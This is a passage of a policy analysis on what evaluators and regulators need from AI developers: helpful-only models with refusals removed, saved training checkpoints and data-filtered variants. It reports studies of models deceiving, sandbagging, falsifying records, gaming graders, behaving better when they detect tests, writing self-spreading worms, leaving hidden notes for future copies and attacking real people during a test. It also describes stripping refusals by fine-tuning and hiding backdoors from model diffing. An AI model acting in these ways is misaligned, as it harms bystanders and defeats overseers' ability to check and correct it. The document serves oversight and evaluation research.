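Harmless tasks have limits, though. Multiple-choice questions measure what a model can recall, not how well it can guide a person through months of laboratory work. OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, and acknowledges that this task is less relevant to a real threat than the design problem it stands in for. Some dangerous skills are also hard to test with a harmless task. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A model with good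 refusal training should refuse to do this, and a harmless version of the task would leave out the skill the test is meant to measure.

A regulator should therefore request a helpful-only model for tests that have no good harmless substitute.

### What developers test and who else gets access

Anthropic divides its tests in much this way. For Mythos 5, it used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for expert attempts to plan attacks, for trials of how much the model helps people, and for automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final model for the automated tests on new weapons, which did not provoke refusals. People outside the company, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, also took part in the biology tests, and participants generally used the helpful-only snapshot.

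Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in a similar way, but its report is harder to follow. Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot, but explains a few pages later that several of the biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. A regulator comparing those scores with another company's could easily compare different kinds of model without realising it, so a reporting rule should require developers to state the model version next to each score.

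OpenAI uses helpful-only versions in areas where it has trained its models to refuse. It also gave one to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, along with a pre-release version of Astra and two versions with safeguards. SecureBio tested practical virology knowledge on the pre-release version and excluded the questions the model refused. It used the helpful-only version for a test of evading DNA screening. According to OpenAI, this was the first time SecureBio had seen a model receive full marks on both criteria, though its experts doubted that the model's plan would be efficient or reliable in practice. Astra averaged 0.728 on this test, barely above the 0.726 scored by its predecessor's helpful-only version.

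Google, by contrast, reported giving outside testers access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters switched off, which would leave any refusal training in place. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, included this in its late 2025 comparison of the access eight developers gave to outside testers. The institute's comparison of testing methods lists helpful-only versions for Anthropic and OpenAI but not for Google. These comparisons cover 2025 models, and Google may have changed its practice since.

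OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that they had given outsiders access to a "helpful-only or base model". This category is too broad for a legal rule. A base model might continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. A company could comply with a loosely worded rule by handing over its base model, and the evaluator would then underestimate what the model can do.

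Government testers, including CAISI in the United States, have also received special versions. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had worked with models from several stages of development and with non-public configurations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Is the helpful-only model a good stand-in?

The main objection to relying on these tests is that a helpful-only model may be less capable than the public version, or may behave more oddly. A regulator might then mistake a low score for proof that the public version is safe.

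How the developer makes the version affects this risk. If it leaves refusals out of post-training, there are no refusal habits to remove, but the different training may make the model differ from the deployed one in other ways. If it trains the refusals away afterwards, it starts from the model it wants to test, but some reluctance may survive and the extra training may damage other skills.

Anthropic trained the refusals out of a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 but found that some reluctance remained. It had another Claude model check 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, for refusals and deliberate underperformance. Researchers read the nine it flagged. In two, the helpful-only version had decided not to try too hard to evade DNA screening. In six others, it considered refusing but did the task. Anthropic concluded that this probably had little effect on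 its results, partly because the model usually pointed out the weaknesses in its own work. That seems reasonable, but the checker could find reluctance only where the model left signs of it in the transcript.

Anthropic also compared the two versions' behavior, using about 1,450 automated investigations of each. The helpful-only version took harmful actions on its own initiative about as rarely as Mythos 5. It was stranger in that it sometimes acknowledged that an AI should not help with a request and then helped anyway.

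A bigger question is whether the helpful-only version is as capable as the final model. Anthropic did not directly compare the performance of the two versions of Mythos 5, although it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. Experts who tested the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 found that it made overoptimistic plans and rarely had new ideas. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the ordinary model too, but noted that they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the experts may have underrated the ordinary model.

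OpenAI did make a direct comparison. It gave Astra and a helpful-only version the same three biology tests, all based on unpublished laboratory data:

| What the model had to predict | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
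| Which mutations will appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly worse on the first test and slightly better on the other two. Neither version came close to a warning level. Since Astra had little obvious reason to refuse these tasks, the comparison mainly checks whether the helpful-only version matches the deployed model's abilities. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only three prediction tests at one company. A helpful-only model could do well on them but still be worse than the deployed model at advising someone through a long project.

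The objection is right that a regulator shouldn't treat a helpful-only score as an upper limit on what a model can do. But on a test that provokes many refusals, the deployed model's score will usually be less accurate.

A sensible rule would require the developer to run both versions on harmless tests in the same field, as OpenAI did. Suppose Norvale's helpful-only model scores 45% on the dangerous chemistry questions, just under the 50% threshold. If it also scores ten points lower than Norvale-1 on ordinary chemistry, the regulator should assume that Norvale-1 may have crossed the threshold. Where both versions can take the same test, the regulator should use the higher score, which is what OpenAI reported for the protein test.

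### Letting evaluators remove the refusals themselves

Evaluators could try to jailbreak the deployed model instead of asking for a helpful-only one, but this is becoming less useful as safeguards improve. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good for the public, but evaluators who rely on jailbreaks will see less of what the model can do.

A more promising alternative is to let evaluators fine-tune the deployed model to stop refusing. Bowen and colleagues tried this on five of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. With Llama 3.1 70B, refusals of the dangerous chemistry requests fell from 46% to 8%, while the score on the multiple-choice questions stayed at 64%. The other four models' scores changed by no more than two percentage points. But Llama 3.3 70B still refused 21% of the dangerous requests, down from 64%.

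The results for open-ended answers are more puzzling. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 15% both before and after it stopped refusing, although it should have risen substantially if refusals had been the only problem. The three smallest models became less accurate, and only Llama 3.3 70B improved, from 15% to 23%. Fine-tuning may have damaged the models' ability to write useful answers, or the measurement may have been poor. Bowen and colleagues suspect the measurement, which is reasonable because one model's accuracy was higher than its refusal rate should have allowed. The experiment therefore shows that simple fine-tuning can preserve what a model knows, but not whether it preserves the ability to explain that knowledge to an attacker. It also used models far less capable than today's best.

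Fine-tuning by evaluators is the better choice when attackers could do the same. This is true of any model with published weights, and may be true of a closed model if the company lets customers fine-tune it. According to Bowen and colleagues, Google placed no restrictions on the data customers could use to fine-tune Gemini 1.5, which made its safeguards trivial to remove. In such cases, the evaluator learns both what the model can do and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

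It is also useful when the company has no helpful-only model and the law doesn't require it to build one, or when the evaluator suspects that the company's version is unusually weak.

For most closed models, a version from the developer is better than one evaluators fine-tune themselves, since it is likely to match the original model more closely. Evaluators may have only a week, and fine-tuning would use up part of it. If several evaluators fine-tune the same model, there will be several dangerous versions to protect instead of one.

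If evaluators fine-tune a model themselves and it then performs a dangerous task well, they have shown that it has the ability, but a poor performance could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the fine-tuning damaged it. A regulator could therefore ask for the developer's helpful-only model first, and keep the right to have evaluators fine-tune the deployed model if the helpful-only model's scores look suspiciously low.

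### What a helpful-only model can't show

Tests of a helpful-only model do not show how the deployed model behaves by default. Anthropic compared the two versions of Mythos 5 but left out measures of how readily they cooperate with misuse, because it expected the helpful-only version to do worse on them. A regulator who wants to know how often a model helps ordinary users commit fraud has to test the version those users get.

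Tests of a model without refusal training (a "helpful-only" version) don't show how strong the safeguards are. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at developing software attacks. But when Fable's filters detect a request about cyberattacks, they block it or pass it to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic found that Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Testing a helpful-only version would have revealed the stronger abilities in the weights, but not that the filters kept most users from accessing those abilities.

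Even tests of the deployed model's refusals can leave out some of its safeguards. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without the filters it uses in its products, so the results reflect only the refusal training.

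## When to ask for checkpoints saved during training

A regulator might want a checkpoint for two reasons. An evaluator may need to start on an earlier copy because the final model isn't ready, or may want to compare several copies from one training run to find out when a behaviour appeared and what caused it. Early testing needs only one recent checkpoint, as close to the release as possible, while a comparison needs a series. A request should state its purpose, because a company can delete a checkpoint used for early testing soon after launch, but a comparison is possible only if the company has kept the series.

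### Testing before the final model is ready

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for deception and sabotage in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found that the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the checkpoint tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo didn't think the checkpoint was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

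Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests. It thought most of the problem was that the checkpoint too readily followed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic then adjusted the training several times and restored a relevant dataset it had left out by accident. It believed the final model behaved roughly as well as other models in use, but it based this on its own similar scenarios and had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model.

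Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and an outside warning is most useful while there is still time to retrain. But outsiders had to trust the company's claim that the fault was gone. A right to test an early checkpoint should therefore come with a right to repeat the most worrying tests on the release candidate, the version the company intends to launch. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. It tested an early checkpoint for three working days, found no sabotage of safety research, and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

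Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 was inconclusive. Apollo received one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, and Anthropic had published the system card by February 6. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that its good behaviour proved little. Better experiments would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic therefore does not treat the work as evidence for or against the model in its system card.

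Signs of this problem had appeared a few months earlier. An early checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no strategic deception on tasks where other models' rates reached 12%. But it also referred unmistakably to being tested 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. According to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5, Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low deception rate.

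More time might have solved Apollo's problem, though an even earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.6 would not necessarily have done so. Building a convincing test can take weeks, while running a finished one can take only days. Evaluators could therefore develop their tests on an early checkpoint and get their results from the release candidate.

Some checkpoints are also worth testing for their own sake. Anthropic's staff used several early versions of Sonnet 4.5 in their work before the release. If a company lets a checkpoint write its code, that checkpoint's behavior matters even if the final model behaves differently.

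### Why an early result may not hold for the release

OpenAI compared the o3 model it released with a late checkpoint from before any safety training. In one test, the model has to record readings that exceed a limit, and can avoid penalties by falsifying them. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of samples at the checkpoint to 0.7% at release. In another test, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will stop its deployment, which gives it a reason to sandbag, or deliberately score low. Misbehaviour rose from 1.7% at the checkpoint to 10.8% at release. A regulator who relied on the checkpoint would have greatly overestimated how often the released model falsifies records in these tests and underestimated how often it sandbags.

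Abilities also vary between checkpoints. Anthropic found that some checkpoints of Opus 4.6 did better on tests related to weapons of mass destruction, while others did better on cybersecurity or autonomy. To be cautious, it counted the highest score any checkpoint achieved.

That is a good rule for abilities. If an early checkpoint can plan an attack, the final model probably can too, since later training is more likely to hide such knowledge than to erase it. If the checkpoint can't, the regulator has learned less, because the model could still gain the ability in later training. But the rule would work badly for tendencies. Regulators would count everything Apollo saw in the early version of Opus 4 against the final model, including faults that Anthropic had since fixed.

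### Comparing checkpoints to find where a behaviour came from

In reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores the model's work, the model might learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, watching the model won't show which it learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to check. It applies the method to four o3 checkpoints without safety training, taken from early to late in the training that built up the model's abilities.

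The researchers changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which OpenAI's grader preferred, for example, single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks.

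The result is how often the model uses single quotes when it believes the grader wants them, minus how often it uses them when it believes the users do. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't fall or rise much further. In this example, the gap in log-odds would be ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2.

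The team did this for three coding habits and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Training each preference in both directions produced 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps in the other pairings changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents, every gap should have widened, so that is probably not the full explanation.

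The team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, but OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
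|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have suggested that training was improving the model. The gap also widened in a second test, on falsifying reports.

The study covers one training run, and the trend was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others. The method also took a lot of trial and error, so if another model showed no gap, the cause might be poor documents. And because the checkpoints had no safety training, the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. A regulator could still use them to ask the developer whether later safety training changed what the model was aiming for or taught it what safety graders reward.

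This kind of study requires fine-tuning checkpoints, and OpenAI's staff did most of that fine-tuning. If a law only let evaluators query a checkpoint, they could not repeat the study unless the developer did the fine-tuning for them.

OpenAI compared checkpoints mainly by reading what the model wrote as it reasoned, which requires much less access. It looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. Over the same part of o3's training, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. Metagaming also increased in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

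The series also made the model's vocabulary easier to understand. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to mean whoever might be checking its work. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, and someone who read only the final model's reasoning could easily miss them. OpenAI also warns that models may eventually stop writing such thoughts down.

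A series of checkpoints can also help detect sandbagging. If a model starts sandbagging partway through training, its scores should drop. Anthropic looked for such drops in about 200 dangerous-capability tasks that it had run on at least two snapshots of Opus 4.6. It flagged eight tasks where an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later one's 70th-percentile score. In three of them, later snapshots had refused, and the helpful-only version scored highly. Anthropic found innocent explanations for three more, but didn't fully understand the last two, which it attributed to harmless variation. It acknowledges that this check could miss subtle sandbagging. The check could also miss sandbagging that was already present in the first snapshot, since scores wouldn't drop.

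A regulator should ask for a series of checkpoints when it suspects sandbagging, when a company claims that a particular change in training solved a problem, or when the deployed model has a worrying tendency whose remedy depends on its cause. It doesn't need them to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Searching for changes nobody suspected

In most of these comparisons, the researchers knew what they were looking for. "Model diffing" compares a model with an earlier checkpoint to find changes that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic looks for internal patterns, each corresponding roughly to an idea, that became more or less active between checkpoints. It found that, on alignment tests, patterns related to being tested were much more active in a later checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 than in an earlier one. A similar search of Opus 4.6 found nothing particularly concerning.

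Other methods need only the models' outputs. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a model and its earlier version on the same ordinary web text. At each point in the text, they noted which possible next words the later model favoured most compared with the earlier one, then counted which words came up most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favour the word "cake" even in unrelated text. Without any hint of what to look for, the method found more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted in test models. It works only if both versions split text into words and word fragments in the same way.

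Auditors can also compare the weights directly. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on) in a small open-weight model. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method ranked a word that named the backdoor among its top ten. But they scored the methods by looking for a word they already knew, while a real auditor would have to recognise it in a list without knowing it beforehand.

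The experiment also showed that each of these methods can be defeated. Training a backdoored model to behave normally on ordinary text hid the backdoor from comparisons of outputs and internal activity, but not from comparisons of weights. Rearranging the model's internal units hid it from comparisons of weights, though the other comparisons still detected it.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a comparison that found undocumented differences between preview and stable versions of Google's Gemini, but the same approach missed a planted assumption that the user was a woman, which rarely affected the answers to the 1,000 prompts used. Model diffing can also produce false alarms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between two checkpoints can come partly from the comparison method. A regulator can use model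 diffing to decide what to test next, but shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that nothing is hidden.

### What makes a checkpoint usable later

A file of weights is not much use by itself. To test a checkpoint two years later, an evaluator would need:

- the weights, complete and unaltered;
- the configuration, including the model's architecture, the way it splits text, the format of its prompts and the settings used in earlier tests;
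- records of the data and training tasks in each stage, and of how the developer scored the results;
- the exact software that ran the model, with a note of the hardware it needs.

For a study like the one on o3, the company should also keep the fine-tuning code. Regulators will rarely need the company to resume the original training run exactly, which would also require the training algorithm's internal state. That state can take up more space than the weights.

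Companies may be tempted to neglect records of the training data, which can help explain a model's behaviour. Anthropic could trace part of Opus 4's early misbehaviour to a missing dataset only because it could check what had gone into the training. In Opus 4.6's training, a technical error let the model's private reasoning influence its reward in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, most of them late. An evaluator comparing checkpoints would want to know which were saved after most of those episodes. Some methods need the data itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one that uses both models and the data from both stages to separate changes caused by fine-tuning from other differences. Regulators could reasonably require companies to keep the fine-tuning data. For the much larger pretraining collection, a detailed record may have to be enough, particularly if the company must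 delete personal or copyrighted material.

The company should also load each checkpoint soon after saving it, run a short set of tests and store the scores. If a later evaluator gets the same scores, the checkpoint still works.

### Which checkpoints to keep, and for how long

There is no established retention period for checkpoints. The following schedule is a starting point that a regulator could adjust:

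| Checkpoint | Why keep it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | To see what post-training changed, and to make new variants | While any model built from it is in use, plus five years |
| Last one before safety training, if there is one | To see what safety training changed | While the model is in use, plus five years |
| Ten evenly spaced points in reinforcement learning | To find when a behaviour appeared | Two years after release |
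| Any checkpoint behind a reported safety result | To check or repeat the result | Two years after release |
| Release candidate and every released version | To investigate incidents | While the model is in use, plus five years |

The o3 study is the best evidence for the two-year period. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Højmark and colleagues published their findings in July 2026, so the old checkpoints were still useful 15 months later. If OpenAI had deleted them after thirty days, as the fictional company Norvale does, the study would have been impossible. The five-year period matches how long companies must keep records of serious incidents under the EU's code of practice. Medicines regulation uses reserve samples for a similar purpose.

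The pretraining checkpoint is worth keeping the longest because developers can train so many other versions from it. To test whether Opus 4.6 hid information in the wording of its reasoning, Anthropic trained two versions of the base model on 11,000 worked maths problems, one with the original reasoning and one with a paraphrase that should have destroyed any hidden message. The two versions performed about equally well, so the wording probably contained little information that a person couldn't read.

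Ten checkpoints during reinforcement learning is a compromise. Two would show that something had changed but not when, and even the four in the o3 study left long stretches of training between them. The rule should space the checkpoints by the amount of training completed, since spacing them by date would be uneven if training paused or sped up. It should also set them in advance, so that a company can't skip a stretch of training that might embarrass it. If a company, like Norvale, has no checkpoint from just before safety training, the closest substitutes would be the pretraining checkpoint and the first reinforcement learning checkpoint.

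The strongest reason to keep the list short is security, because many of these checkpoints will refuse few or no requests and would be valuable to a thief. Storage also costs money, though how much depends heavily on the number of copies the rule covers. Companies abandon many training runs, and keeping checkpoints from all of them would add risk for little benefit. The duty should cover only runs that produce a model the company releases or its staff use widely. Since a company may not know at the start which runs will qualify, it should save checkpoints during each run and delete them if it abandons the run.

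Developers should also stop deleting checkpoints when someone raises a serious concern. If an evaluator reported 23 months after the release that Norvale-1 was hiding its mistakes, Norvale should have to keep the whole series until the investigation ended.

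## When to ask for a model trained with some data left out

Testers could use a model trained without certain documents to find out whether a dangerous ability comes from those documents. They might also use one to get around evaluation awareness, since a model that has read less about safety tests might behave more naturally in them.

The evidence for these two uses is uneven. Several teams have removed knowledge from small models by filtering the training data. But no developer has publicly reported building a full-scale model with less knowledge of tests, and leaving documents out may not be enough to produce one.

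### Finding out where an ability comes from

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on data without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model scored every document for harmfulness, and the team removed those above a threshold. They then added other documents to the filtered data so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

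On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced the margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction Anthropic reports. The filtered model was not significantly worse at general knowledge, coding or prose.

The result shows that the removed documents contributed to the ability, but the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. The filtered model also kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's small lead. Either the filter missed some relevant documents, or the filtered model could work out some answers from ordinary science.

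The choice of filter also mattered. A larger model following written instructions was best at identifying harmful content in the team's generated sample documents. But when the team added it as a second check on real data, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. A regulator should therefore judge a filter by its effect on a trained model rather than by how well it sorts sample documents.

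In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also tried to restore the missing knowledge. (This O'Brien is not the author of the briefing on evaluation awareness.) They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

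The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. The models strongly resisted learning it even after 10,000 steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred. A low score from a filtered model is therefore fairly good evidence that it lacks the knowledge, but a model trained to refuse may score low despite having it.

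However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. A model that can search the web might find it there, so evaluators should test a filtered model with the tools its users will have.

Regulators should also check whether a model can answer the test questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard biology test, and they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

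Filters that remove whole documents can miss a dangerous sentence in a harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to have dangerous skills, so they tried to filter out medical knowledge as a stand-in. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth after document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at biology.

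Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which suggests it would also work on much larger models. But medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, so an ability that draws on many ordinary subjects would probably be harder to remove.

A regulator can decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without knowing where an ability came from, but the source matters more when deciding what to do about that ability. For example, Norvale, the fictional company, might plan to publish the weights of its next model and argue that the model is safe because its training data contained no advanced virology. The regulator could then ask for the small filtered and unfiltered models that Norvale used to choose its filter. If those models already exist, Norvale would only have to share them.

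### Two versions from one training run

Training a second model from scratch is expensive, and the two models may differ for reasons unrelated to the missing documents. Gradient routing might avoid both problems. Cloud and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues developed it in 2025 in work linked to Anthropic. During training, the developer lets the chosen documents change only a reserved part of the network. The developer can later delete that part to get a model with much less knowledge of those documents' subject, or keep it to get the full model.

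Rathi and Radford note that the method may also cope better than filtering with documents the developer has mislabelled. In principle, once the reserved part begins to specialise, it will also absorb related material that nobody labelled.

This would suit a regulator well, since the two versions would come from the same run and have seen the same data. But the developer must choose the documents before pretraining begins, so a request after release would come too late. It must also train its commercial model in an unusual way, which could affect the product.

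If Norvale used reinforcement learning on the whole network during post-training, anything the model learned about tests at that stage could end up outside the reserved part. Norvale could instead delete the reserved part first and post-train the two versions separately, but the versions would then differ in more than the deleted part.

### How often models notice tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It did not necessarily behave differently in all of those runs. Awareness shaped a choice in a smaller share of Anthropic's audit transcripts, 43%, which cheema notes was up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An AI judge produced these numbers from readings of the models' internal states. Cheema complains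 that they don't show whether the models' choices became better or worse.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no evaluation awareness to showing nearly as much as their US rivals within a few months.

A model's written reasoning can badly understate how often it knows it is being tested. O'Brien's briefing cites UK tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so the newer model was better at recognising tests and mentioned them less.

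Regulators mostly worry that a model will behave better when it notices it is being tested. A small experiment suggests that this now happens. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment.

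But awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

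A model's interpretation of a test's purpose may affect its behavior more than whether it recognizes the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a wrong one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real use.

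### Would leaving documents out make tests more natural?

The idea of withholding such documents is several years old. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) suggests keeping research on AI safety and machine learning out of training data, and withholding exact test procedures even from models that help with safety research. A version on a discussion forum, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, lists what a model would need to know to deceive its trainers, including how training works and differs from deployment. More recently, Chen and colleagues suggested filtering out papers that describe effective strategies for deception and sabotage.

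These proposals are for training models in general, though a developer could use the same filter for a version kept for testing. The filter would probably help when a model would otherwise recognise a published test. If Norvale-1 was trained on a paper describing a fake company and the choice its AI assistant faces there, it may recognise the scenario at once, while a model trained without the paper would have to work out that it was a test.

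More capable models may well do that from small clues in the scenario, and no filter could remove the general reasoning this takes without ruining the model. A model with web access could also look up the missing information during a long task, as with the missing biology in *Deep Ignorance*.

Models can also learn to recognize tests through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's comparison of o3 checkpoints showed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" while they work. A model graded on many thousands of tasks can learn to look for a grader without reading about one.

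When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5, it removed one likely cause of models mentioning that they are being tested. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had trained on prompts resembling "honeypots", which are scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave badly, and Anthropic left these out for Opus 4.5. The forum post *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports from the system card that Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic suspected this was partly because other training had encouraged Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind users' requests.

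Anthropic changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one change. The honeypot prompts were also part of post-training, not documents from the internet. The experiment does show that removing an obvious source of evaluation awareness may achieve little if the rest of the training rewards reasoning about a prompt's purpose.

If withholding test descriptions turned out to help, a developer could also leave them out of the deployed model's training data. The developer would then not need a special version, because the tests could be run on the model people use. The main drawback is that a model trained without information about AI safety would be less useful for safety research and might give the public poor advice about AI.

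Filtering only test scenarios and procedures out of the training data would largely avoid that drawback. Developers could do this without a new duty to build model variants. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that policy can encourage such measures.

### What happens to a model that hasn't read about AI

The closest thing to a test-ignorant model comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. Like the *Deep Ignorance* models, its models had 6.9 billion parameters. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. One model learned from ordinary data, and another learned from data with most text about AI filtered out. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents.

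The team then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one good and one bad choice. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. On scenarios drawn from articles about AI, the ordinary model made the bad choice 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a separate set drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

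Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. The team trained another model on unfiltered data plus invented documents in which AIs behaved well. These documents made up about 1% of the total. On the questions from articles, this model chose badly 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

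These results complicate the case for a test-ignorant variant. Removing text about AI changed the models' tendencies as well as their knowledge. If Norvale did the same, its variant might misbehave less because it was trained on fewer stories about rogue machines. That could cancel out any increase in misbehaviour from failing to recognise the tests, and the regulator would see no gap between the variant and the original model. A filter that removed many examples of good behaviour could instead make the variant misbehave more and widen the gap.

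The scenarios were also much simpler than the tests that worry regulators. Models of this size can't carry out long tasks with software tools, and the team did not use the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading developers rely on. Experiments on small models can show where a piece of knowledge comes from, but someone would have to build a far larger model to find out whether a filter would stop a leading model from recognising tests.

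A large test-ignorant model might also be unable to do some of the most important tests. To check whether a model would sabotage AI safety research, evaluators have to give it AI safety research to do. A model that had never read any might fail because it didn't know enough about the field.

### If one model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios and the other in 9%

Suppose Norvale nevertheless builds an ablated version of Norvale-1, trained without documents about AI safety tests. Evaluators run both models through the same 1,000 scenarios. Norvale-1 misbehaves in 20 of them (2%) and the ablated model in 90 (9%).

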